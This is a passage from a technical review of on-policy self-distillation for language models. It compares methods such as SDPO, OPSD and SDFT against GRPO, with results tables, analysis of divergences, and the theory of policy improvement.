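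Filtering needs at least one success, but an error message is available after every failure. Hübotter and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from these messages alone by training on one hard problem at a time. They chose nine problems on which 64 ordinary attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution, and kept only problems that at least one method eventually solved.

SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. SDPO also solved one problem that the other two methods did not, after 321 attempts.

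At the start, the model solved almost none of these problems, even with feedback from one failed attempt. But the teacher was useful long before it could write a correct answer, because it could lower the probability of specific mistakes. Search and filtering can't do this without some measure of partial success.

### Worked solutions as hints

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave the teacher a complete worked solution. Its method, OPSD, trained on up to 30,000 mathematics problems. The student generated one answer of at most 1,024 tokens for each problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each, which made its maximum token count per problem about 125 times as large.

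The table shows average accuracy on three competition tests:

| Model | Before | Copying the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The same solutions helped as hints, but training the models to copy them made all three worse. Zhao and colleagues blame the solutions' terse style, which shortened the models' reasoning.

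The comparison with GRPO is less clear. The "best" columns report checkpoints chosen by their test scores, which inflates the results for both methods. At step 100, OPSD is behind GRPO's best on the two larger models. OPSD's one large win over GRPO is on the smallest model, the opposite of SDPO's pattern. This may be because following a full solution requires less skill than diagnosing a fault from an error message, but neither paper tests this.

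Some of the training signal also had little to do with mathematics. The teacher and student differed far more on connecting words, which set the style of the reasoning, than on numbers and operators. Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss at each position. Without the cap, the smallest model's accuracy collapsed during training.

### Demonstrations as hints

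In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) wanted models to learn new tasks without *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old skills. The usual approach, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains the model to reproduce expert demonstrations. In their alternative, SDFT, they show the teacher the demonstration and ask it to answer in the model's own words.

They also explain why the log-ratio can replace a reward. Suppose a policy π is updated to maximise reward r minus β times its KL from the old policy. The best new policy, π*, is proportional to π · exp(r/β). Rearranging gives

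r = β · log(π*/π) + a constant.

Normally we know the reward r and have to find the optimal policy π*. SDFT assumes that the model already behaves like π* when it is given a demonstration. The log-ratio between this teacher and the student, which is the same model without the demonstration, then gives the reward that the demonstration implies.

Shenfeld and colleagues checked the assumption on a tool-use task. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the examples on its own and 100% when given the matching demonstration. They read 50 answers by hand and found the reasoning sound in all of them. The teacher (the model with the demonstration) was also closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. Training towards a closer teacher disturbs less of what the model already knows.

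To test new knowledge, they used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended:

| Method | Direct questions, fully correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the article text | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Giving the model the right article at test time | 91% | 100% |

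An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, and no single training answer contains that information. SDFT's larger lead on these questions suggests that the model had learned the facts and could combine them. The hint contained both the article and the answer. When it contained only the article, accuracy on direct questions fell to 75%.

A model trained on science questions, tool use and medicine in turn kept its earlier skills with SDFT but lost them with fine-tuning. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a reason, based on a simulated learner navigating a graph. Each hint changed the teacher only at the junction where the learner had gone wrong, and training then left the learner's other choices mostly alone. This was partly built in, because the experiment also capped how far a hint could move the teacher.

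Model size mattered again. On science questions, SDFT scored lower than fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. SDFT took about four times as long to train as fine-tuning. Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they were given no such text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly removed these phrases, but Shenfeld and colleagues call that a heuristic fix.

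### Learning from a critique

Feedback can also come from a person or another model commenting on an answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer, read a critique and try again. They then trained it to give the second answer on its first try. This training is off-policy because the model wrote the second answer after reading the critique.

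They weight each second answer by its reward minus an average, and the choice of average matters. Suppose first attempts succeed 10% of the time and second attempts always succeed. Subtracting the average of the second attempts gives every answer a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing even though every second answer is correct. Subtracting the average of the first attempts gives each one a weight of 0.9.

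The method raised accuracy on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars from 5.8% to 80.2%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO. Its lead on a standard mathematics test was much smaller, 54.8% against 52.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second attempt but hardly changed the first, which shows that learning to use a critique is different from learning to answer well without one. The method did much worse when the feedback indicated only whether the answer was correct.

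The critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, so these gains partly come from distilling a stronger model. Song and colleagues also trained the learner to predict the critiques, and that scored even higher on the puzzles, at 88.0%.

### Keeping the teacher steady

If the teacher always uses the student's latest weights, a random change in the student immediately changes the teacher, which can then reinforce it. A common remedy is to average the weights slowly. After each step,

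teacher's weights = 0.99 × teacher's weights + 0.01 × student's weights.

The starting weights still make up half of the average after 69 steps, so a brief fluctuation has little effect but lasting progress gets through. Hübotter and colleagues compared this with other teachers on the programming problems:

| Teacher | Best accuracy by step 90 |
|---|---|
| Latest student | 36.1% |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8% |
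| Slow average | 49.3% |
| Latest teacher mixed with the starting one | 50.6% |

Training eventually broke down when the latest student was the teacher. The other three teachers gave similar results, so in this experiment the teacher's stability mattered much more than its improvement. Shenfeld and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using an averaged teacher instead of a frozen one, while Zhao and colleagues chose a frozen teacher. A frozen teacher provides only one improved policy to imitate, so the loop loses the compounding that defines it.

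The choice of divergence also affects stability. SDPO uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each policy with the average of the two:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = ½(p + q).

Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, so a single surprising token can't dominate an update. For example, if the teacher gives two actions equal probability and the student always picks one of them, forward KL is infinite but Jensen–Shannon is only 0.216.

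Reverse KL isn't always the best choice. Zhao and colleagues compared three divergences on one competition test, where the model started at 36.7%. After 50 training steps, it scored 43.9% with forward KL, 37.5% with reverse KL and 36.9% with Jensen–Shannon. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but also got better results from forward KL, so a divergence's guarantees don't determine how well it trains a model.

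### Can the gain be predicted?

A developer can measure how much a hint helps before doing any training. Snell and colleagues had already found that explanations which helped the teacher more also tended to help the student more after distillation, with a correlation of 0.75 over ten tasks. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, report a much tighter relationship on LiveCodeBench. They tried six teacher inputs, including error messages, general advice, another attempt's solution and a control with no hint. For Qwen3-8B, the results fit the line

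final gain = 1.49 × initial gap − 0.003,

where the gap is the teacher's accuracy minus the student's before training. The line accounts for 95% of the variation. A hint that gives the teacher a 10-point lead predicts a final gain of about 14.6 points. The student can overtake the original teacher because the teacher improves during training.

For Olmo-3-7B the slope was only 0.66, so the same lead predicts 7 points. A developer would need a few full training runs to find the slope for a new model. The Olmo fit is almost perfect, but its reported correlation and p-value imply only three data points. With one type of hint, four Qwen3 sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters also fell on a line. He et al. left out their 14-billion-parameter runs as inconclusive.

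SDPO's experiments include a counterexample to the law on the same model and benchmark. The teacher reached 42.4% accuracy with a successful attempt as its hint, and 42.5% when error messages were added. Under the law, the two resulting students should score nearly the same, but they scored 42.6% and 48.3%. The error messages made the teacher much better at correcting the student's answers while barely improving its own.

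In October, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more widely in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, using 16 kinds of hint, three models and three tasks that require many actions in a row. On one task, the gap predicted the results well, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.96. On another, the correlations ranged from −0.56 to 0.46. In that task, the teacher could copy the last action of a successful run without carrying out the steps before it, which raised the teacher's score but gave the student little to learn.

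Zou and colleagues propose measuring where the hint changes the teacher's predictions. A separate judge marks the steps where the student went wrong. Their measure is how much more the hint lowers the probability of the student's tokens at those steps than at the same positions in other attempts at the task. It correlated positively with final performance in all nine combinations of model and task, though the weakest correlation was only 0.10. The gap is still an easy first check, as long as the teacher can't score well by copying the answer.

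### Use in commercial models

At least one developer reports using self-distillation in a released product. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor trained its coding agent, whose runs can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of calls and then recovers, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short reminder of the available tools just before the mistake, uses the model with that reminder as the teacher, and updates the student on that turn only. It also runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole run during the same training. The company applied the method to coding style and communication too.

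Cursor gives no comparison with a model trained without the hints, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from them. Applied Compute, which sells training tools, offers self-distillation as a built-in feature. It says the method is relatively simple to run, and that the hard part is choosing hints and checking that the model has learned the intended behaviour from them.

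## Does the extra information do the teaching, and can it do harm?

Putting a worked solution in the teacher's input gives the teacher the answer. It also changes the style of text the teacher predicts, because a model that can read the solution has little need to hesitate or double-check. Training passes both on to the student. The student could therefore improve without learning anything from the solution, or get worse because it copied the style. Several groups tested these possibilities in 2026, mostly on competition mathematics.

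### How a solution removes doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first measured the change in style. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, and 100 problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They gave it hints of varying detail and counted how many times it used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

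| Text added to the problem | Correct | Length in tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Fine-tuning the model on 800 of its own correct answers lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition test with 30 problems. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when the model had written the answers without a hint, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution in view. The second set of answers was also about one-sixth as long as the first, so this experiment can't separate the effect of less doubt from the effect of shorter answers.

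On-policy training did similar damage. Training on mathematics with SDPO cut the same model's AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO also cut the score of Qwen3-8B by 12.1% and that of Qwen3-1.7B by 45.9%. These drops appear to be relative to the starting score, which would put the first model at about 32% after SDPO. The model's score fell less when the hint was a solution without its reasoning, but it still ended below its starting point.

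The divergence between teacher and student was 1.9 to 6.8 times the average at words of doubt such as "Hmm". A teacher with the solution in its input gives these words a low probability, so training makes the student less likely to write them.

To test whether this causes the harm, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO and penalised the ten words, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is better evidence than the correlation, although penalising words in the middle of correct reasoning could disrupt that reasoning in other ways. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty raised its count from 8.8 to 31.4 words but didn't prevent the drop.

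Repeating the loop made things worse. A teacher that slowly averaged in the student's weights did more damage than a frozen one, because a more confident student produces a more confident teacher. But on the programming problems, a teacher updated this way had done at least as well as a frozen one.

### Why the harm appears on unfamiliar problems

In chemistry and programming, SDPO had both shortened answers and raised scores. Kim and colleagues suspect this result depends on how many kinds of problem the model must handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the programming test reuses the training problems. The mathematics set has about 14,000 problems, and its tests use different ones.

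They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. The model's *thinking mode*, in which it writes a long block of reasoning before the answer, was off. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, its training score fell behind GRPO's.

On unfamiliar tests, SDPO lowered the model's score most when the training set was smallest, and even with the full set the model scored below where it started. GRPO's results improved as the number of training problems grew.

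A model that practises a few kinds of problem can learn a reliable method for each, so checking mostly wastes tokens. On a new problem, its first method may be wrong, and it then needs to try another. One AIME question asks for the number of ways to fill a 2×3 grid with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The SDPO-trained model correctly found that each column's digits must add up to 9 and the top row's digits to 8. It then ignored the top-row condition and counted 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grids. The GRPO-trained model checked its conditions repeatedly and got the right answer, 45.

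Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Steering the Teacher* that students reconsidered their reasoning less, and that they justified steps by citing a reference solution they didn't have. They adjusted the teacher's internal activations to discourage such citations and encourage reconsideration, but left the solution in its input. This returned both behaviours to the original model's rates and gave higher accuracy than standard OPSD, which suggests that much of the harm comes from the teacher's style and can be avoided.

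### Does the solution have to match the problem?

If the teaching depends on the solution's content, a solution to a different problem should be useless. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and telling it that the solution was not a hint. They kept the student, the loss and the training procedure the same as in OPSD.

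For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 45.0% with the matching solutions and to 55.8% with the unrelated ones. They ran more variants on Qwen3-4B, with thinking off for both teacher and student:

| Teacher's extra text | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2% |
| Solution to the same problem | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8% |
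| That algebra solution with an error added | 36.0% |
| Correct answer only | 18.7% |
| Physics problems and solutions | 18.7% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
| None | 1.2% |

The teacher didn't need the correct solution, but arbitrary text didn't work. A substantial mathematical example may work by showing what a solution should look like, which then affects the teacher's predictions for the student's answer.

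The collapse in the last row is odd, because if the teacher and student had exactly the same input and starting weights, their predictions would match and training would change nothing. Some other difference must have caused it, perhaps in the wording or formatting of the teacher's prompt. Each row is a single training run, so the smaller differences between rows may be noise.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, ran similar substitutions with less encouraging results. They trained five models on responses of up to 1,024 tokens and averaged accuracy across the models and four competition tests. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point with either a matching or an unrelated solution, and by 5.0 points with an answer alone.

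They also tried giving the teacher a wrong answer as the hint, and both student models scored higher after this than after training with the correct one. On a set of problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with the correct answer and to 42.2% with a wrong one. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse with both, falling from 63.5% to 57.4% with the correct answer and to 58.9% with a wrong one.

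### From the solution to the student

These results could mean that the hint is useless, or that the teacher interprets the solution correctly but fails to pass it on. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) looked for the point of failure in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Qiu and Agarwal first checked whether the teacher could use the solution. On problems that a model had failed in 12 attempts, the teacher scored at most 3% with the problem alone, between 41% and 64% with the matching solution, and under 2% with another problem's solution. The matching solution also helped the teacher recover from a student's error, though it could often reach the right answer without finding the mistake. When shown partial answers that already contained an error, it recognised only 13% to 25.5% of them as wrong.

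The second check was whether the solution produced useful targets for individual tokens. The solution changed the teacher's predictions in every setting, but they usually diverged from the student's about as much on correct answers as on incorrect ones. Using the teacher's preferences to choose among four continuations raised success by 5.7 points for the smallest model. The changes for the other two models, 0.7 and −1.2 points, were within the noise.

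Qiu and Agarwal found that students made the largest lasting gains when the teacher had thinking on and the student had thinking off, and that the teacher did not need to see the solution. After 100 steps, students whose teachers saw only the problem led students whose teachers also saw the solution by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Only the 1.4-point lead could be noise. In what they call *reasoning arbitrage*, the student learns to do with thinking off some of what the same model can already do with thinking on.

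Finally, they trained students directly on corrections confirmed by an automatic check, to test whether the students would apply corrections without help. These students became better at predicting corrections but recovered from errors less often than students given ordinary OPSD training. Replacing all the ordinary training with corrections left the 4B model 7.3 points below its starting accuracy across five tests. This small pilot had at most 25 held-out questions per model, and the models already solved 86% to 92% of them.

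Solutions did help in one experiment. With thinking on for both teacher and student, a teacher that sees only the problem starts out identical to the student and provides no training signal, so any gain must come from the solution. Standard OPSD lowered the three models' accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while a variant called Purified OPSD raised it by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The variant discounts predictions that come from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model's predictions.

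### Why a full solution presses on every token

There are many correct ways to write a proof. A student might call a quantity n where the solution calls it k, or do two steps in the opposite order. The teacher then gives lower probabilities to the student's tokens even where the student is right.

These small disagreements add up. Suppose the solution lowers the teacher's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 for each of 500 correct tokens, and from 0.6 to 0.05 for one wrong token. Each correct token has an advantage of ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12, and the wrong one has −2.48. The correct tokens together contribute −58.9, so the wrong token accounts for only 4% of the total negative advantage.

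In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) replaced the solution with a critique that follows the student's steps. A 32-billion-parameter critic, QwQ-32B, reads the problem, the reference solution and the student's answer. It copies the correct steps almost word for word, replaces the first wrong step and finishes the solution in the student's style. The teacher tends to give the student's correct tokens high probabilities because the critique in its input repeats them. The probabilities it gives the student's tokens drop sharply only after the student goes wrong.

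The critique has to quote the correct steps word for word and stop before the error. When it quoted the whole answer and added a correction at the end, the teacher also gave the wrong tokens high probabilities. When it only marked a step as correct without quoting it, the teacher again gave other wordings higher probabilities.

With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the results on 30 test problems were:

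| Training | Average accuracy | At least one of 12 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution as the hint | 30.56% | 86.67% |
| Step-by-step critique as the hint | 35.83% | 90.00% |

Average accuracy with the critique was 16.11 points higher than with GRPO and 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution. The 5.27-point margin is 19 more correct answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint for each measure, so the exact margins are unreliable. Some of the gain over GRPO may come from the much larger critic, or from thinking being enabled for the teacher but not the student.

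### Can a teacher that only scores find the mistake?

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, argue that the solution helps so little because the teacher only scores the student's answer, without writing anything itself. Finding an error requires comparing the answer with the solution, which itself takes reasoning. A model can work through that comparison while writing a critique, but it isn't prompted to do so when it only scores.

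They tested this on logic puzzles and mathematics, using three models and errors that two AI judges had confirmed. For each wrong answer, they measured how much the hint changed the teacher's predictions just after the first error, compared with its effect after correct sentences. The results are in standard deviations, and zero means the hint had the same effect in both places. When the hint was a reference solution, the averages ranged from −0.17 to 0.21. When it was a critique by GPT-5.2, which had read the same solution, they ranged from 0.63 to 1.20. Critiques by the models themselves gave 0.13 to 0.54.

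The critique also brought back some of the doubt that solutions remove. On the logic puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues looked at the tokens where the hint had a large effect. With a critique, the teacher's top prediction became a word such as "Wait" or "But" at 24% of these tokens after an error, compared with 8% after correct sentences. With a solution, the figure was 5% in both cases.

However, being able to write doesn't guarantee that a model will find the error. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a confirmed error in 57% to 67% of wrong answers, but Qwen3-1.7B did so in only about a fifth of its own wrong answers. Qiu and Agarwal's teacher models missed most of the errors in partial answers even with thinking turned on.

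The training results are also less one-sided than the measurements. Maniparambil and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles and tested it on larger ones. Adding critiques to GRPO raised accuracy by 5.5 points, adding a teacher that sees the solution raised it by 5.8, and adding both raised it by 9.7, so the two seem to provide partly different information. The solution-based method used here compares a correct hint with a wrong one to cancel out changes in style, which may explain why it did better than its weak signal at errors would suggest.

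### What could reconcile the results?

Thinking mode explains many of the disagreements. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with matching solutions and varied only which side had thinking on:

| Student in training | Teacher | Student in the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | 53.5% | 50.7% |
| On | Off | On | 53.5% | 36.6% |
| Off | On | On | 53.5% | 56.2% |
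| Off | On | Off | 15.8% | 19.6% |
| Off | Off | Off | 15.8% | 15.2% |

Accuracy rose only when the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off. Accuracy still reached 55.4% when the third row's teacher did not have the solution. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports a similar pattern for SDFT on Qwen3-4B, where training with thinking on lowered scores by 8 to 11 points on three tests and turning it off largely avoided the loss.

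This changes how to read OPSD's large win over GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 model, because that student also had thinking turned off while its teacher had it on. Ichihara and colleagues kept this arrangement, removed the solution, and still found gains on all three tests. Kim and colleagues found that the student improved early under the same arrangement, then steadily got worse.

Thinking mode can't fully explain why the results differ. With thinking off on both sides, Ichihara and colleagues' 8B model gained 16.5 points from matching solutions, while Li and colleagues found an average loss of 0.6. Training length may be part of the reason, since Ichihara and colleagues also saw performance deteriorate when they trained for longer.

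Answer length matters too. Li and colleagues found that the teacher and student disagree most near the start of an answer, and that training on the first 256 tokens of a 1,024-token answer worked better than training on the last 256. Zhao and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Kim and colleagues allowed 20,480. But SDPO still fell behind GRPO on the competition tests when Kim's team cut the limit to 4,096.

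The choice of model has a less consistent effect. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, stronger models generally lost more accuracy. After 50 training steps, OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B from 34.0% to 38.0% using 0.66 GPU-hours, while GRPO reached 37.1% using 114 GPU-hours. For Qwen3-8B, OPSD lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 60.8%, while GRPO lowered it only to 63.4%. Kim and colleagues found the opposite with SDPO, which hurt the 1.7B model most.

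The task may matter most, because it determines how much the hint adds to what the student could work out alone. In SDFT's test on recent natural disasters, a teacher that saw only the question could not have supplied the facts. Zou and colleagues found that observations from the environment and advice based on past mistakes often helped agents, though models with long reasoning benefited less consistently. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a worked solution adds less.

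## Does a step toward a better teacher always improve the learner?

In policy iteration with a table, no round makes the policy worse. But a neural network usually moves only part of the way toward its teacher before the next round starts, and it may be unable to match the teacher. A partial move can lower reward even when the teacher is better than the student.

### Policy gradients as imitation

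Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises average reward. REINFORCE, one of the oldest, samples runs from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each run in proportion to its total reward. Ghosh and colleagues rewrite this as imitation. Let π(τ) be the probability of a whole run τ, R(τ) its reward, which can't be negative, and J(π) the policy's average reward. The improvement step builds the target

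target(τ) = R(τ) · π(τ) / J(π).

The gradient of the forward KL from this target to a new policy is −Σ target(τ) ∇ log π(τ). Substituting the target gives the REINFORCE update, up to a constant factor and a minus sign. So REINFORCE takes one gradient step toward the target, then builds a new target from the changed policy. With pass-or-fail rewards, the target is the policy restricted to its successes, as in the ten-attempt example. STaR takes many gradient steps on those successes instead of one.

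The target also comes with a guarantee. If μ is the old policy and π is any new one, then

J(π) ≥ J(μ) · [1 + KL(target, μ) − KL(target, π)].

The proof writes J(π) as the sum of R(τ) · μ(τ) · π(τ)/μ(τ) and applies the inequality x ≥ 1 + ln x to the ratio. It follows that any policy with a lower forward KL from the target than the old policy must have a higher expected reward, even if training stops early. If the model that succeeds 20% of the time lowers its KL from 1.609 to 0.916, the bound guarantees a new success rate of at least 34%. This is looser than the 40% from the expectation-maximisation bound, but it covers rewards other than pass or fail. It holds for steps of any size, whereas the approximation that motivates PPO guarantees improvement only for small ones.

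The bound applies only when the target is the policy's own behaviour reweighted by its true reward, so a step toward a teacher that is merely better on average is not guaranteed to improve the learner.

Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, or MPO, reweights the policy differently. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an improvement step with the same objective as in SDFT's derivation, but with the reward replaced by Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, and the KL weight written as η. The solution is

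q(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(Q(s, a)/η),

and the imitation step then fits the network to q with forward KL. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.5 and 0, and the policy's probabilities are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), for an average reward of 0.45. With η = 0.5, the target is (0.26, 0.67, 0.07) and averages 0.595. With η = 0.1, the target picks the best action 95% of the time.

PPO fits the same framework with the KL reversed. Ghosh and colleagues note that PPO's target depends only on the action values, and that reverse KL pulls the policy toward the single most valuable action. This can quickly make the policy deterministic, so PPO needs to clip its updates, whereas MPO's forward KL makes clipping unnecessary.

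### Good targets that the learner can't copy

Suppose a learner can't tell two equally common situations apart. Going left earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, going right earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and waiting earns 0.8 in both. The learner waits 80% of the time and goes each way 10% of the time, so it averages 0.74. The teacher sees a hint that identifies the situation. It goes the correct way 80% of the time and waits otherwise, so it averages 0.96.

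The student has to use the same probabilities in both situations. Under forward KL, its best fit is the average of the teacher's two policies, which is 40% left, 40% right and 20% waiting. This earns only 0.56, so a perfect imitation step makes the student much worse.

The return-weighted target is a smaller improvement, averaging 0.83, and the student's best fit to it earns 0.76, a small gain. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that an improvement step that suits the learner can be better than one that produces the best possible target.

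They showed this in a maze of four rooms, with a policy that had to use the same move probabilities everywhere. Raising the action values to a higher power before reweighting made the target favour the best moves more strongly. With forward KL, the policy learned faster at first but settled on a suboptimal solution. It reached the optimum when they either matched the divergence to the power or gradually reduced the power to 1.

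Privileged information creates the same problem whenever the student can't infer what the hint contains. But a better teacher can lower reward even when the student can copy it exactly.

### The covariance condition

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, worked out how a small step toward a fixed teacher changes reward. They assume a *natural-gradient* step, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes rather than by how much its parameters change. For a single decision, such a step changes each action's probability by

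−(step size) · p(a) · [g(a) − average of g],

where p(a) is the student's probability and g(a) is the derivative of the loss with respect to p(a). Multiplying by each action's reward and adding up gives

change in average reward ≈ −(step size) · Cov(r, g).

The covariance is the average of r · g minus the product of the averages of r and g, all taken under the student's policy. Reward rises only if the covariance is negative, meaning the loss pushes down hardest on actions with low reward. The teacher's average reward doesn't appear in this condition.

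For reverse KL, g is ln(p/q) plus a constant that cancels. For forward KL, g is −q/p. Take the three actions and the student from the MPO example, and add a teacher with probabilities (0.5, 0.05, 0.45):

| | Best action | Middling action | Worst action | Average under the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Student, p | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | |
| Teacher, q | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | |
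| Reverse KL, ln(p/q) | −1.609 | 2.639 | −0.811 | 1.524 |
| Forward KL, −q/p | −5 | −0.071 | −2.25 | −1 |

The teacher's average reward is 0.525, higher than the student's 0.45. For reverse KL, the average of r · g is 0.1 × (−1.609) + 0.7 × 0.5 × 2.639 = 0.763. The covariance is 0.763 − 0.45 × 1.524 = 0.077, so reward falls by 0.077 times the step size. For forward KL, the average of r · g is −0.525, which is minus the teacher's average reward. The covariance is −0.525 + 0.45 = −0.075, so reward rises by 0.075 times the step size.

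Both losses take probability from the middling action, which the student uses much more than the teacher does. Since that action's reward is halfway between the other two, expected reward stays the same if half of the probability goes to the best action and half to the worst. Forward KL moves each probability in proportion to q − p, which sends 62% to the best action. Reverse KL sends only 40% there. The teacher's probability is 5 times the student's for the best action and 2.25 times for the worst, but reverse KL uses the logarithm of these ratios, which shrinks the difference between them. Its step also scales with the student's own probability, which is twice as high for the worst action as for the best.

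With forward KL, the first-order gain always equals the teacher's reward minus the student's. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that self-distillation with *f-divergences*, a family of measures that includes both KLs and Jensen–Shannon, doesn't guarantee improvement. That is true of the family as a whole, but forward KL does guarantee improvement for a single decision. Jensen–Shannon is close to neutral in the example, at −0.003 times the step size.

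The guarantee depends on the natural gradient. In this example, an ordinary gradient step on the logits lowers reward with either loss, by 0.052 times the step size for reverse KL and 0.023 times the step size for forward KL. Language model training uses neither kind of step exactly, so the theory does not guarantee improvement even for one decision.

The drop is also temporary if the teacher stays fixed. Repeated natural-gradient steps on reverse KL take the student through weighted geometric averages of its starting policy and the teacher's. Its reward falls from 0.45 to 0.437, returns to 0.45 when the teacher's weight reaches about 54%, and ends at the teacher's 0.525. If the loop rebuilds the teacher from the student, stopping during the dip may produce a worse teacher for the next round.

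### Do hinted teachers point the right way?

With the right teacher, a small step that reduces either forward or reverse KL improves the learner. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a pass-or-fail reward and an MPO-style target, proportional to π · exp(R/β), forward KL, reverse KL and the policy gradient all give updates in the same direction. Reverse KL satisfies the covariance condition here because ln(p/q) is a constant minus R/β, so it falls as reward rises. This result supports self-distillation to the extent that a hint changes the model's predictions in the same way as a reward would.

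Adhinarta and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between training gradients and the policy gradient on held-out problems. A similarity of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means they are opposed. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, GRPO with thinking off had a similarity of +0.118. Six versions of OPSD ranged from −0.172 to −0.157, whether or not the teacher saw the correct solution. OPSD's similarity was negative on all four sizes of Qwen3, but on Olmo3 no method's similarity differed clearly from zero.

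The gradient's direction at the start of training predicted the result poorly. OPSD with a thinking teacher raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking off from 19.3% to 33.1%, and to 44.6% when the teacher didn't see the solution, although both gradients pointed the wrong way. A first-order argument covers only one very small step, while these models took up to 200 steps toward a teacher with a much better style of reasoning.

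The programming experiments had a mismatch in the other direction. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the SDPO comparison with separate problems for training and testing:

| Model | GRPO similarity | GRPO accuracy change | SDPO similarity | SDPO accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 | +3.7 points | −0.167 | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 | +4.9 points | +0.013 | −0.5 points |
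| Olmo3-7B | +0.422 | +2.6 points | +0.062 | −9.9 points |

SDPO did worst on Olmo3, where its similarity was slightly positive. The accuracy figures are more informative than the gradients here, and they confirm that SDPO's lead over GRPO in the original programming test came from reusing the training problems. SDPO did learn those problems well, including test cases it had not seen.

### Why long answers are harder

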